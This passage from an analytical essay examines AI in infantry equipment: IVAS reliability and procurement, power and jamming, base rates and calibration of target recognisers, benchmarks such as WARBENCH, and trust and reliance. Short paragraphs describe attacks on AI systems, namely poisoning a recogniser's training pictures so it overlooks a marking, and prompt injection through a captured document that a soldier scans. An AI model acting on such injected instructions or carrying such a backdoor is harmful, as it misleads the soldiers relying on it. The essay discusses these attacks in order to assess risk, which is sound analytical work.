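A prototype met the requirement for system aborts in March 2022, but IVAS 1.0 did worse in the trial that followed. DOT&E's account of the longer trend is confusing because it says the time between aborts has declined since a 2021 prototype, then describes it as improving. The test summary described in Stars and Stripes also lists an improvement. The average time between essential function failures did not improve across three successive versions.

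Reducing aborts alone would help less than it sounds, because a headset that loses the rifle-sight picture as a leader takes aim still counts as working. When the display goes black, the leader at least knows to reach for the old goggles. Neither public account gives either measure in hours, so nobody outside the programme can use the formula above to work out a squad's chances with IVAS.

### Whether soldiers' dislike should count

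The Army asked soldiers for their opinions of the IVAS goggles throughout development. The inspector general's auditors reviewed 56 survey questions from one test in 2021 and found both positive and negative answers, although the results are blacked out in the published audit. They criticised the lack of a minimum level of soldier acceptance for the goggles. Without one, they warned, the Army might spend up to $21.88 billion on a system that soldiers would not want to use.

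The Army's acquisition chief objected that this sum was a ceiling covering ten years and possible sales to other services and countries. He also argued that acceptance is hard to measure objectively, because tired, cold soldiers who know their old equipment well may reject something better. He gave the replacement of horses by motor transport as another example. He didn't want soldiers' opinions to decide whether a system was ready for production. DoD OIG answered that each programme could set its own target.

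The Army was right that soldiers can be wrong about new equipment, but to show that they are, it needs evidence that they perform better with the equipment they dislike. In 2022, soldiers disliked IVAS and also performed worse with it. If the Army had set a target in advance, such as 70% of soldiers preferring the new goggles after two weeks of practice, a survey that fell short could have stopped production, or at least forced someone to justify producing the goggles anyway. IVAS officials themselves told the auditors that soldiers wouldn't use the system unless they loved it.

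### Buying before testing

In December 2020, a year and a half before the trial at Fort Bragg, the Pentagon authorised the Army to buy up to 10,000 sets. The Army cleared the first sets for delivery in August 2022, after the trial. They cost about $46,000 each, according to Task & Purpose. The Army planned to give them to units focused on training while Microsoft worked on the faults.

Microsoft changed the software to make versions 1.0 and 1.1 more reliable, and gave 1.1 a better low-light sensor. Microsoft tested these changes itself in 2023, and DOT&E watched parts of the tests. The Army never gave version 1.1 an operational test, in which ordinary soldiers use the equipment under realistic conditions.

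Version 1.2 was a redesign, and the programme office tried it with soldiers at several events. In August 2024, for example, two infantry squads checked how well it worked with their weapons, how good its sensors were and whether its network could support robots. But DOT&E notes that the programme did not intend these events to be operationally realistic. An assessment planned for April 2025 should have provided realistic conditions, but the Army cancelled the assessment in the same month that it approved the transfer of the contract to Anduril.

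By then the Army had bought nearly 10,000 sets of the first two versions. It later decided not to issue them and is now putting them into storage, though GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) says it may use some for testing. GAO blames the decision to start production with little evidence from realistic tests. The design made the loss worse, because the Army cannot update or reuse their components. In a statement quoted in Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*, the Army called the sets' operational reliability "not acceptable".

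### The case for the later designs

Defenders of the idea can reasonably say that the trial tested an early version. In Shephard Media's *IVAS 1.2 receives ‘very positive’ feedback in initial trials, says US Army*, Doug Bush, then the Army's acquisition chief, called the first feedback on version 1.2 "very positive" and said that engineers had fundamentally redesigned the system for infantry work. *IVAS* (Markiewicz, 2026), an article on the Army's website, still calls the system "undoubtedly impressive" because it promises better awareness and easier communication.

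The Army now says that version 1.2 improved low-light vision and reliability sufficiently but cost too much to produce in large numbers. But GAO concluded that the redesign had not adequately addressed poor low-light performance or the weight on the helmet. The cancelled assessment could have helped settle the disagreement. Soldiers have since worn version 1.2 on patrols at the US-Mexico border, where they used it to spot and report migrants, according to Task & Purpose's *Soldiers using IVAS headsets, Dronebusters at the US-Mexico border*. That suggests the headsets work well enough to be useful on patrol, but nobody there was testing how they affect shooting in combat.

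The newest designs respond to soldiers' complaints. Anduril has put the display in light glasses and simplified the controls. In its EagleEye family, the battery sits in the chest plate instead of on the helmet, according to Task & Purpose. This should be easier on the neck, although the soldier still carries the battery. It is less clear whether these changes will reduce eyestrain and nausea much. Some users of commercial headsets get similar symptoms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026), so the display itself may be partly responsible.

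Public evidence on SBMC is still limited. The exercise at Camp Beauregard in August 2025 used the old IVAS headsets with new software. Rangers tried Anduril's phase-one hardware in 2026 at the company's own test site, in what it calls field-like conditions. DefenseScoop reported in August that Anduril was still waiting for the Army's permission to release the Rangers' comments. Rivet has delivered prototypes, but the Military Times report on the delivery included no test results. Elbit planned to test its own prototypes in 2026. None of these accounts gives the hours between failures or the share of soldiers who felt ill, and none compares a squad wearing the new equipment with one using the old.

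Another prototype could make that comparison easier. L3Harris makes one of the night-vision goggles that soldiers preferred to IVAS in 2022. Munoz reports in *L3Harris, Anduril to unveil SBMC prototype at Project Convergence* that the company planned to connect those goggles to Anduril's Lattice software for an Army exercise in summer 2026. If one squad used the goggles with Lattice and another used them without it, testers could see how much the shared information helps on its own. In the IVAS trial, any benefit from the map was hard to separate from the effects of a heavy headset and a poor sensor.

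More evidence should come. The Army plans to give the version 1.2 sets to brigades for continuous assessments and use the feedback in the first phase of SBMC. DOT&E has promised to cover SBMC in its annual reports. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also ask GAO for an independent analysis of the benefits and drawbacks, including cognitive overload.

### Power for three days

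Batteries run down at a roughly predictable rate, so the formula for random breakdowns doesn't apply to them. If nine soldiers start with full batteries at the same time, all nine may need new ones at about the same hour. In its report on the 2021 tests, DOT&E asked the Army for a plan showing how soldiers would recharge during a 72-hour mission.

Land Warrior's battery eventually lasted 12 hours. Each soldier would therefore need six full charges for the 72-hour mission, and a nine-soldier squad would need 54, before allowing for spares or cold weather. Soldiers can make the battery last longer by switching off the display, but then they don't see the warnings it was meant to show. They can also recharge from a vehicle if the squad stays close to one.

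The Army has had this problem with its wider network too. C4ISRNET (2022) reported that DOT&E had judged an earlier set of tactical network equipment "not operationally suitable" because of the extra supply burden on the unit. The Army replied that the network had performed well and improved communications, but accepted that power plans, training and cabling needed work. The two assessments could both be right, because a network can help a company fight and still require more batteries than the company can carry and charge.

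At a trial of supply robots in Hawaii in November 2026, an Army colonel said that it was difficult to transport batteries across the Pacific and keep them performing in Arctic cold. Some soldiers there preferred engines that burn ordinary military fuel, according to MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements*. Soldiers cannot wear an engine on patrol, but a robot with one could perhaps carry the squad's spare batteries or recharge them, although the noise would be a drawback.

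### Jamming and lost positions

A jammer transmits on the same frequencies as a radio, so that the receiver can't pick out the intended signal. The longest links usually fail first. In open ground, a signal from a drone 3 kilometres away arrives about 10,000 times weaker than one from a soldier 30 metres away, if both transmit with the same power. The squad's members could therefore still share their positions with each other after losing contact with the drone and the neighbouring squad. The last known positions of the drone and that squad might stay on the display.

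The 2022 trial found weaknesses in IVAS against cyberattack and electronic warfare, but the details are classified. Jamming equipment can be small. In April 2026, American light infantry trained with an electronic warfare system mounted on a small squad vehicle, according to Defence Blog's *US Army tests TEWS-I system on GM-built squad vehicle*. An enemy squad might well have something similar nearby.

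The U.S. Army now practises for jamming and lost links with its wider network, NGC2. The Army's *Emulating the invisible threat* describes a method for imitating the loss of satellite and mobile-phone links that testers can repeat exactly, so they can compare two versions of the network under the same interference. In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division held an exercise in Colorado with cyber and electromagnetic attacks modelled on real threats. The Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* presents the exercise as a successful step towards wider delivery, but it doesn't report how many links failed or how long they took to recover. Because the exercise involved a division's network, it also didn't test an infantry headset under jamming.

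Satellite positioning is easy to disrupt because the signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. An enemy can block them, which leaves the receiver without a position, or imitate them, which may make it calculate a false one. A false position is more dangerous because the display may look normal. If the system places the leader 20 metres too far along the street, it may draw the map marker for the target building over the house next door.

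The software could still draw the red box despite this, because it uses the camera image rather than the leader's location. But it needs that location to compare the target with friendly positions, so a headset with a false position could put an accurately placed box around one of the squad's own soldiers. Motion sensors and cameras can track the leader's movement for a while without satellites, but small errors build up as the leader walks.

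In April 2026 the US Space Force cancelled a new ground control system for its positioning satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion. GAO reports that the Space Force therefore can't make full use of some advanced functions on satellites already in orbit. GAO doesn't identify those functions, so the effect on soldiers' receivers is uncertain. Soldiers will probably still need another way to check where they are, such as matching a map to a recognisable street corner.

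### Being found or captured

Every transmission can help an enemy find the soldier who sent it, even if encryption hides the content. A receiver with a suitable antenna can measure the direction a signal comes from, and two receivers in different places can estimate the sender's position from where lines drawn in those directions cross. At 3 kilometres, a direction error of 2 degrees puts the estimate about 100 metres off, which may be close enough for a drone to start searching.

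This conflicts with the shared map. If each of nine soldiers transmits a position every second, the squad sends 32,400 signals an hour. Sending one a minute reduces this to 540, but a soldier walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 90 metres between updates. Lower power and very short transmissions help with both problems to some extent. A squad can also stop transmitting and only receive, but its soldiers then disappear from everyone else's map. Squads probably need different settings for a long approach march and for the minute when two of them enter the same building.

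Losing a headset to the enemy could be worse than being overheard. The Congressional Research Service warns that weaknesses in a system like SBMC could expose databases and the locations of American forces. An adversary who gained control could distort the shared picture of the battlefield, make the software misidentify people or take command of drones. The warning is about security flaws in general, but a headset taken from a casualty while still logged in might give an enemy some of this information and control without hacking.

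Headquarters can cut a missing headset off from the network, but only after learning that it is missing, and an order to erase its memory won't arrive if the radio is off or jammed. The headset could also lock itself when the soldier takes it off. That protects the data even if nobody notices the loss, but it might also lock out a medic who needs a wounded soldier's radio, or a squad leader who took the glasses off briefly to wipe off rain.

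## How often the AI is wrong, and why

Even with a full battery and a working radio, a headset can put a red box around the wrong person. A squad leader can't tell how likely the person in the box is to be an enemy from the single accuracy figure often given for the AI, such as 95%, because that also depends on what share of the people in front of the camera are enemies.

### What an alarm is worth

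A hypothetical recogniser marks 95% of armed enemies and wrongly marks 5% of everyone else. In a busy town, 1 person in 50 might be an armed enemy. In a town that most residents have fled, it might be 1 in 2. The table shows the recogniser's results for 1,000 people in each town.

| | Busy town (1 in 50) | Emptied town (1 in 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies marked | 19 of 20 | 475 of 500 |
| Others marked by mistake | 49 of 980 | 25 of 500 |
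| Alarms that are right | 19 of 68 (28%) | 475 of 500 (95%) |
| Enemies among unmarked people | 1 of 932 (0.1%) | 25 of 500 (5%) |

The software is equally good in both towns. Most alarms in the busy one are false because the recogniser has 980 chances to make a mistake about a resident and only 20 to be right about an enemy. The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

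P(enemy | box) = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

Here s is the share of enemies that the recogniser marks, c is the share of other people it leaves unmarked, and p, the base rate, is the share of enemies among everyone it scans.

The rule is simpler in odds. A box multiplies the odds that a person is an enemy by s/(1 − c), which is 19 for this recogniser. In the busy town the odds rise from 1:49 to 19:49, so a person in a box is still more likely to be a resident than an enemy. For 95% of the boxes there to be right, the recogniser would have to mark no more than about 1 resident in 1,000 by mistake, instead of 1 in 20.

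Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. The recogniser classifies 95% of people correctly in both towns, but a program that never marked anyone would classify 98% correctly in the busy one. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many unmarked people are enemies. In the emptied town the boxes are believable, but 1 unmarked person in 20 is an enemy, so a window without a box is much less reassuring there than in the busy town.

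Nobody can give the squad leader an exact base rate, because it depends on the neighbourhood, the hour and what has just happened, and it can change within a minute. But a rough guess is enough to tell very different situations apart. If someone has just fired from the upstairs window, the odds were high before the box appeared, whereas the box is weak evidence on a street full of families at suppertime.

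A second alarm helps if it is independent of the first. In the busy town, two independent alarms on the same person would raise the probability that the alarm is correct from 28% to 88%. The next image from the same headset isn't independent, because anything that caused a false alarm in the first image, such as a coat on a hook, is still in view. An image from a drone on the other side of the building is closer to independent.

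Training a model to raise fewer false alarms can make it miss many more objects. *CFCamo* (2026) reports tests of a model that looks for camouflaged objects, using 250 pairs of pictures with and without the hidden object. When training examples with an object outnumbered empty ones by three to one, the model found 90.4% of the objects but raised false alarms on 50.8% of the empty scenes. With equal numbers, it found 70% and raised false alarms on 12.8%. With three empty examples for every one with an object, it raised no false alarms but found only 16.4% of the objects. If one scene in 50 contained a hidden object, about 10% of the alarms from the model trained on equal numbers would be correct.

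Laboratory scores can omit false alarms on empty scenes, because researchers have mostly trained and tested camouflage detectors on pictures that all contain a camouflaged object. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?*, added 1,000 empty backgrounds and 2,000 pictures of objects in plain view. One leading detector had an average false-alarm rate of 97.4%, and another had 49.3%. These averages are a little unfair because they count a box around a plainly visible animal as a false alarm if the animal isn't camouflaged. On the empty backgrounds alone, the rates were 94.8% and 20.2%. Many of the pictures show insects and other wildlife, so these percentages don't apply to soldiers. But a military recogniser would have the same fault if its developers used only pictures that contained a gunman.

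### What "80% likely" should mean

A display could show a probability next to the box. The number is useful only if it is calibrated, which means that things labelled 80% likely are true 80% of the time. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) defines perfect calibration in a form that, for a single label, comes to

P(label is right | score = s) = s

for every score s. A recogniser's raw score doesn't automatically meet this condition. Developers can adjust the training to bring the scores closer to it, or correct them afterwards against examples with known answers. If boxes with a score of 0.9 turn out to be right 70% of the time, the display should show 70%.

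To be useful, a recogniser has to be well calibrated and also give gunmen higher scores than residents. If 2% of the people in the busy town are enemies, a program that labelled everyone "2% likely to be an enemy" would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help soldiers tell gunmen from residents.

A confidence figure also depends on the base rate. If the developers calibrate the recogniser on pictures in which half the people are enemies, they can truthfully label its boxes "95%". In the busy town, the same boxes would be right 28% of the time, even if every image looked just like those in the calibration set. A soldier who sees 95% on the display cannot tell that the number came from a different mix of people. The 97% face match in Padgett's scenario has the same weakness, because its reliability depends on how many other people the software scanned.

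Calibration can fail much more badly when the images change. The best-known military example is a US Air Force experiment from 2021, which Defense One described in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Developers gave a target recogniser images from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slant, then switched to one that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" while its confidence was 90%. His recollection covers one experimental program and doesn't include the number of images, and recognisers have improved since. But the failure is still relevant because the program's confidence score did not reflect the change in view.

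The usual corrections don't solve this. According to *Expectation Consistency Loss*, they assume that the data in use resemble the data the correction was based on. Developers can recalibrate for a new place if they have information about it, but *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) says this has limited practical use when the changes are diverse and unknown. The alternative is to train the model to be less confident in general. That seems sensible for infantry, who can't collect a few thousand labelled pictures of the next town before they enter it, although a less confident model can still be wrong.

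### When the field differs from the training data

A recogniser learns whatever often appears with a label in its training pictures, including things unrelated to the target. If most of the tanks in the pictures stand on sand, the sand may contribute to the score. The model then does worse in a forest, and nobody may notice until it is used there. The Pentagon's Maven project, which uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite images, has had this problem. Its training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate dropped in other terrain.

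Weather changes the image as well. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes two studies of software that finds cars and people in street scenes. In one, researchers trained a detector on one collection of pictures and tested it on another, and most of its errors were missed objects. In the other, researchers corrected a detector's confidence scores for foggy pictures, but it still located objects less well than in clear weather, so accurate confidence scores don't guarantee accurate detection. Missed objects are the bigger worry for the squad leader because they have no box with a low score to prompt a second look.

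Thermal images are also hard for AI to interpret. A person who stands out against a cold wall may be almost invisible against one that has been in the sun all day. *YOLOatr* (2025), a paper on target recognition in thermal video, notes that the images vary with weather, time of day, viewpoint and the sensor's settings, and that leading detectors do worse on them than on ordinary pictures. Soldiers would rely on thermal images most at night, when they have the fewest other ways to check what the AI has detected.

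AI can misidentify a target when its outward appearance changes. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a recogniser on pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It performed substantially worse on 303 real pictures of seven of those types under branches, netting or special multi-spectral covers. The pictures were mostly close-ups in which the vehicle was still easy to see. The hard part was telling one type from another, since six of the seven have a similar hull, turret, barrel and tracks. The seven include the Russian T-90, the American M1A2 and the German Leopard 2, so a mistake about the type could also be a mistake about the side.

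The same researchers partly remedied this by using image-editing AI to add camouflage to the training pictures and retraining the recogniser. Its score on a standard 100-point scale for finding and naming objects rose by 20.1 points for branches and 14.4 for netting. The gain was only 4.4 points for the multi-spectral covers, which the editing software handled badly, even after the researchers had tuned the software on real examples. This is good evidence that developers can prepare a recogniser for changes they expect, but the method helps less when the enemy starts using a new cover.

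People are even harder to classify than vehicles because their clothing and behaviour vary more. A winter coat can hide a rifle. In some regions a farmer may carry a rifle, while the most dangerous person on the street may be a drone pilot holding a small controller. A model trained to treat anyone with a rifle as an enemy would mark the farmer and miss the pilot. Better image quality wouldn't fix this, because the model would mislabel both people even if it identified the rifle and the controller correctly.

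### Deliberate deception

Unlike fog, an enemy can adapt to the recogniser. Camouflage aimed at recognisers may disturb only the features that the model uses, so that a soldier can plainly see a person whom the software leaves unmarked. The same method can also make the software draw a box where there is no one. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of recognition in radar images, lists resistance to such interference and to electronic jamming among the requirements for a usable system.

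Decoys lower the base rate, which is the share of apparent targets that are real. If an enemy sets out nine convincing dummy guns for every real one, a recogniser that can't tell them apart will be right in only one alarm in ten, however good it is at finding guns. The dummies only have to look real to a camera at the distance where someone decides to fire, even if they wouldn't fool a person who walked up to them.

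An enemy can fake satellite positions or send a false radio report of a platoon in a building. Software that combines reports with images may then treat an unclear shape as confirmation of the false report. When several sources feed one display, a soldier may not be able to tell which ones the enemy has tampered with.

An adversary who can add pictures to a training set, or change their labels, might train the model to overlook a particular marking. The model would then pass its ordinary tests and fail only when the marking appears. Military pictures are scarce, so developers often use public ones. Stein and colleagues, for example, took their test pictures of camouflage from the web, where an adversary can also publish pictures.

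Language models can also be attacked through the text they read, because text can carry instructions as well as information. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) questioned Microsoft's Copilot about military uses and listed risks including hidden instructions in the text a model reads (prompt injection) and tampering with the model itself. A captured document that a soldier scans for translation could contain such an instruction. There are no public figures for how often any of these attacks would succeed against a soldier's headset.

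### What the Army trials have measured

The US Army calls its version of this software aided target recognition, because a person is supposed to confirm what it finds. Army trials in 2025 showed that it can run on a squad's drone. At an exercise in California, a small drone took off, searched an area and sent back possible targets without further human control (Lafontaine, 2025, *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*). The targets appeared on the Nett Warrior devices that soldiers already carry. A squad leader called it "a game changer", but Lafontaine gives no count of correct detections, false alarms or misses. As of August 2025, the Army had not yet issued the software to units.

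The Army ran another trial that autumn at Fort Carson, Colorado, as part of its work on NGC2. Major General Patrick Ellis said in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025) that his division had spent a week training the AI on the wrecked vehicles its gunners use as targets. The AI then identified one of them as a tank in a drone's video, which started an artillery mission. The trial shows that the link from the camera to the gun works, but it was an easy test of recognition because the AI had trained on the old vehicles on that same range. According to ExecutiveGov, Ellis also said that the AI did well on single targets and that tests with several at once were still to come.

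Breaking Defense reported that BAE Systems is putting similar software into the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, and training it on pictures from a simulator. This avoids the shortage of real pictures. But a simulator contains only the kinds of mud, smoke and clothing that someone thought to include, so the software still needs testing on real scenes.

Maven has the longest record, though its users are analysts at headquarters rather than infantry. Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its first deployment, in Somalia. Yet during one raid it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. In later tests it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Such a tool can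 still be useful to an analyst who has a minute to check each alarm and far more video than anyone could watch. Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) makes a similar distinction, that algorithms can search more than people can but not necessarily more accurately. Scale is worth much less to the squad leader, who has one window to look at and two seconds to do it.

More recent accounts of Maven give speeds instead of error rates. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as was possible before. It also says that human analysts check the AI's labels and that speed does not weaken judgment. It doesn't give the share of labels that are wrong, so readers can't test the claim about judgment.

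The gap is wider for infantry, because there are no public field figures for how often a recogniser worn by soldiers raises false alarms or misses targets. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has an entry for the Army's IVAS programme but no separate one for aided target recognition. The 95% in the example at the start of this discussion could therefore be too high or too low for the real equipment, and nobody outside the programmes can say which.

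### WARBENCH and the small-model problem

Unlike recognisers, language models can describe a situation correctly and still recommend something unlawful. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. The scenarios leave out the names of countries, places and weapons, and two experts in military law annotated each one. The model takes the role of a commander and writes a plan. Some scenarios contain a legal obstacle, such as human shields or a military target next to a hospital.

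The nine models were three leading commercial models that run in data centres, three large models with downloadable weights, and three small models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. A model's compliance score is the share of the scenarios' legal tests that its plans pass. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92%, and the other two commercial models scored 88.5% and 85%. The large downloadable models scored between 75.6% and 82.2%, and the small ones between 31% and 38.5%.

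The models mostly broke the law because they failed to recognise that it applied. Those that mentioned more of the relevant legal limits also complied more often, while the small models frequently approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning their protected status. When Li and colleagues switched on a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem before it answers, compliance rose by a modest 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, but reasoning takes time that a soldier may not have.

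A small computer has little memory, so developers often compress a model to fit. They can cut each parameter from the usual 16 bits, which allow 65,536 possible values, to 4 bits, which allow only 16. A model with 3 billion parameters then shrinks from about 6 gigabytes to 1.5 and usually runs faster, but each parameter is only a rough approximation of its original value. Li and colleagues compared the small models at 16 and 4 bits on a gaming laptop.

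| Model | Compliance, 16 bits | Compliance, 4 bits | Time, 16 bits | Time, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 12.0% | 28.5 s | 18.4 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 14.5% | 31.2 s | 20.3 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 7.5% | 26.8 s | 17.1 s |

Compression damaged legal compliance more than it damaged tactics. The Llama model's compliance fell by about three quarters, while its decision-quality score, already very low, fell by about two fifths. The compressed models were also still too slow, meeting the benchmark's 5-second limit for a decision in less than 15% of scenarios.

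WARBENCH also tests how models handle missing and false information. The decision score of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40% of the facts were removed, and to 0.48 when 40% were replaced by conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. The models tended to pick one version and ignore the contradiction instead of asking for clarification. An enemy who plants false reports may therefore do more harm than one who only cuts communications.

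There is reason to be cautious about some of these numbers. The three AI models that scored the answers were also among the nine tested. They used checklists written by experts in military law, and their scores matched those of human experts 85% to 93% of the time on a sample of 27 scenarios. Errors of that size could easily reverse the order of the leading models, but they can't plausibly explain the difference between 92% and 31%.

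The choice of small models is a bigger limitation. All three are general-purpose models with no military training. Phi-3 Mini and Llama-3.2-3B date from 2024, but Qwen3.5-4B, which was new at the time of the tests in January and February 2026, did only slightly better. Stronger models have appeared since, so the results are a poor guide to the best that a developer could now put on a soldier's computer. They are more useful for judging what happens if someone compresses a free small model and issues it to soldiers.

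The time limit would also be harder to meet on equipment a soldier can wear, because the laptop's graphics chip drew about 150 watts, far more than a soldier's batteries could supply for long. The models wrote out a complete plan, though, and a one-line warning that a building is a hospital would take much less than 17 seconds. Li and colleagues report no scores for human officers on the same scenarios, so 92% might be better or worse than a tired lieutenant would score.

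### EdgeRunner 20B

An October 2025 study by a model's developer found contrasting results. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, further trained an openly available model with 20 billion parameters on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They compared it with GPT-5, then one of the strongest models run in data centres, on four sets of questions about infantry and other combat arms, combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. Both models answered at low, medium and high reasoning settings, giving twelve comparisons. EdgeRunner 20B did significantly better in three and significantly worse in two, with no significant difference in the other seven.

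Three of the four question sets are small, so some results described as "too close to call" include wide gaps. On the 142 cyber questions at the medium setting, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5, but the uncertainty was large enough that the comparison counts as a tie. The set of 5,000 general questions is more informative. On that set, EdgeRunner 20B did worse at the low setting and better at the other two.

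Combat medicine is the clearest weakness. At its highest reasoning setting, EdgeRunner 20B made 52% more errors than GPT-5 did at medium, and roughly 69% more than GPT-5 did at high. More reasoning also seemed to make EdgeRunner 20B worse on these questions, since its errors rose from the low setting to the medium and again to the high. A soldier treating a casualty might well choose the highest setting, assuming it is the safest.

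FitzGerald and colleagues withheld the absolute scores, which makes the 52% hard to interpret. EdgeRunner 20B would get about 3 answers in 100 wrong if GPT-5 gets 2 wrong, but about 30 if GPT-5 gets 20 wrong. They also kept the question sets secret for national security reasons, although they invite US military staff to ask for an audit. An AI model graded the answers here too. AI also helped write the questions in three of the sets, and Army officers checked them. Keeping the questions secret stops other developers from training their models on them, but it means outsiders have to rely on the company's own report of how its product did on the company's own test.

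EdgeRunner 20B runs with most of its parameters compressed to about 4 bits, so compression at that level doesn't have to ruin a model, even if the WARBENCH results could suggest otherwise. But its makers started from a model already designed for that format, and it is several times larger than the small models in WARBENCH. They also didn't publish a comparison with an uncompressed version or test whether the model respects the laws of war. It is safest to test a model again after compressing it, in the form that soldiers will use.

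It isn't obviously faster either. FitzGerald and colleagues measured the original 20-billion-parameter model at 95 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on a powerful laptop and 23 on a light one. They put the average answer to their military questions at 2,625 tokens, including the reasoning. At those speeds, an average answer would take about 28 seconds on the first laptop and nearly two minutes on the second, which is fast enough for a repair manual but too slow to be useful for the window.

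### Knowing the rule and noticing that it applies

EdgeRunner 20B and the WARBENCH models were tested on different kinds of task, so their results don't contradict each other. EdgeRunner's questions have correct answers in official documents. A model trained on those documents can answer from memory, and each question makes its subject clear. In a WARBENCH scenario involving a hospital, the model has to pick out one sentence about an aid station from the details of terrain and troops, connect it to the relevant rule, and change the plan to follow that rule.

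Medicine is an example of the difference. When to apply a tourniquet is a question of doctrine, but a medic in a dark stairwell with two casualties and one tourniquet first has to find out who is bleeding and from where. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) therefore scores what a model recognises in pictures of treatment separately from what it knows about the correct procedure. In one check, the testers swapped the pictures for ones of a different treatment. Four of the five models then chose the original answer less often than the 20% expected from guessing among five options, as they should if they were using the pictures. The fifth, Phi-3.5-Vision, still chose it 33% of the time, so part of its score apparently came from the wording of the questions.

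A model can answer questions about doctrine very well and still be poor at this second task. It may also answer the same question differently on another day. When Johansson and Riihonen repeated a conversation with Copilot on a different day, its suggestions changed for no apparent reason. That was an older model, and the question was only about which documents to summarise, but a squad that has rehearsed with one answer would not want a different one during a fight. None of these studies tested the same model on both EdgeRunner's questions and WARBENCH's scenarios, so it is still unknown how well a good score on the questions predicts a good score on the scenarios.

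## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The squad leader has to act on the red box or ignore it without knowing how often it is wrong. The outcome depends on how good the software is, what the leader thinks of it and what the leader then does. People often call all three "trust", which makes it hard to work out what went wrong after a bad decision.

A system is trustworthy if relying on it is justified for a given task in given conditions. A recogniser might be trustworthy for trucks in daylight but not for people at dusk. Trust is the soldier's attitude, an expectation that the system will do its job when the soldier is exposed to the consequences. Reliance is behaviour, here acting on the system's cue. Researchers can measure trustworthiness by testing the equipment, trust by asking soldiers about it, and reliance by watching them use it.

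Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can easily occur separately. Suppose a soldier distrusts the display because it wrongly marked a coat on a hook yesterday. When a figure moves and there is no time for a second look, the soldier still fires at the box the display draws around it. Anyone who only counted how often soldiers follow the display would record this as trust. Another soldier learned to trust the same software during a month on a desert range, where nearly every box was right, and still trusts it in a busy town, where most boxes are wrong. A third ignores a new headset that finds gunmen better than the naked eye does, because an earlier headset failed every night.

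A campaign to raise trust would help only the soldier with the good new headset. It would make the soldier in the busy town more dangerous and give no extra time to the soldier who fired in a hurry.

### Why more trust is the wrong aim

According to CSET's *Trusted Partners*, a report on human-machine teams, defence research has focused more on technical features meant to "build trust into the system", such as transparency, than on studying trust in such teams directly. These features may well make a system better or easier to check. But if soldiers trust a system more when it hasn't improved, they will follow more of its cues, both correct and wrong.

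*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the 1980s, when researchers found that people followed advice from computers even when it was clearly wrong or irrelevant. In an influential 1997 article, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is relying on it too little. They also described abuse, in which designers or managers automate a task without enough thought for the people who have to work with the result. Giving squad leaders a stream of boxes to confirm, with two seconds for each, would be an example of abuse.

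Misuse is often automation bias, which means acting on a machine's output, or on the absence of one, despite contrary evidence. Disuse can be algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an output that is more likely to be right than one's own judgment. The crew of the warship USS Vincennes did this before shooting down an airliner in 1988.

In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See proposed a better aim than high trust: calibrated trust, which matches what the automation can do. They added the idea of resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in the automation's ability. A leader who trusts the red box to the same moderate degree everywhere might be right on average but would have poor resolution, trusting it too much in the busy town and too little in the emptied one. Infantry move between such places within a day, so poor resolution is probably as dangerous for them as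 too much trust.

Even well-calibrated trust doesn't guarantee good decisions. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. Calibrated reliance is therefore a more useful goal. It means that soldiers act on the AI's advice when, and only when, doing so gives a better decision than their own judgment. The right amount of reliance therefore depends on the soldier as well as the AI. A soldier who can barely see the window has more to gain from a mediocre recogniser than one with a clear view.

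A single outcome also can't show whether a soldier's reliance was calibrated, because the soldier may have good reason to follow a cue and still be wrong, or may follow a bad cue and be lucky.

### When to act on a cue

Let p be the probability that the figure in the window is hostile, given the box and everything else the leader knows. C(F) is the cost of shooting a friend or civilian, and C(M) is the cost of sparing an enemy. The expected cost of shooting is (1 − p) × C(F), because shooting is a mistake only if the figure isn't hostile. The expected cost of holding fire is p × C(M). Shooting has the lower expected cost only when

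p > C(F) / (C(F) + C(M))

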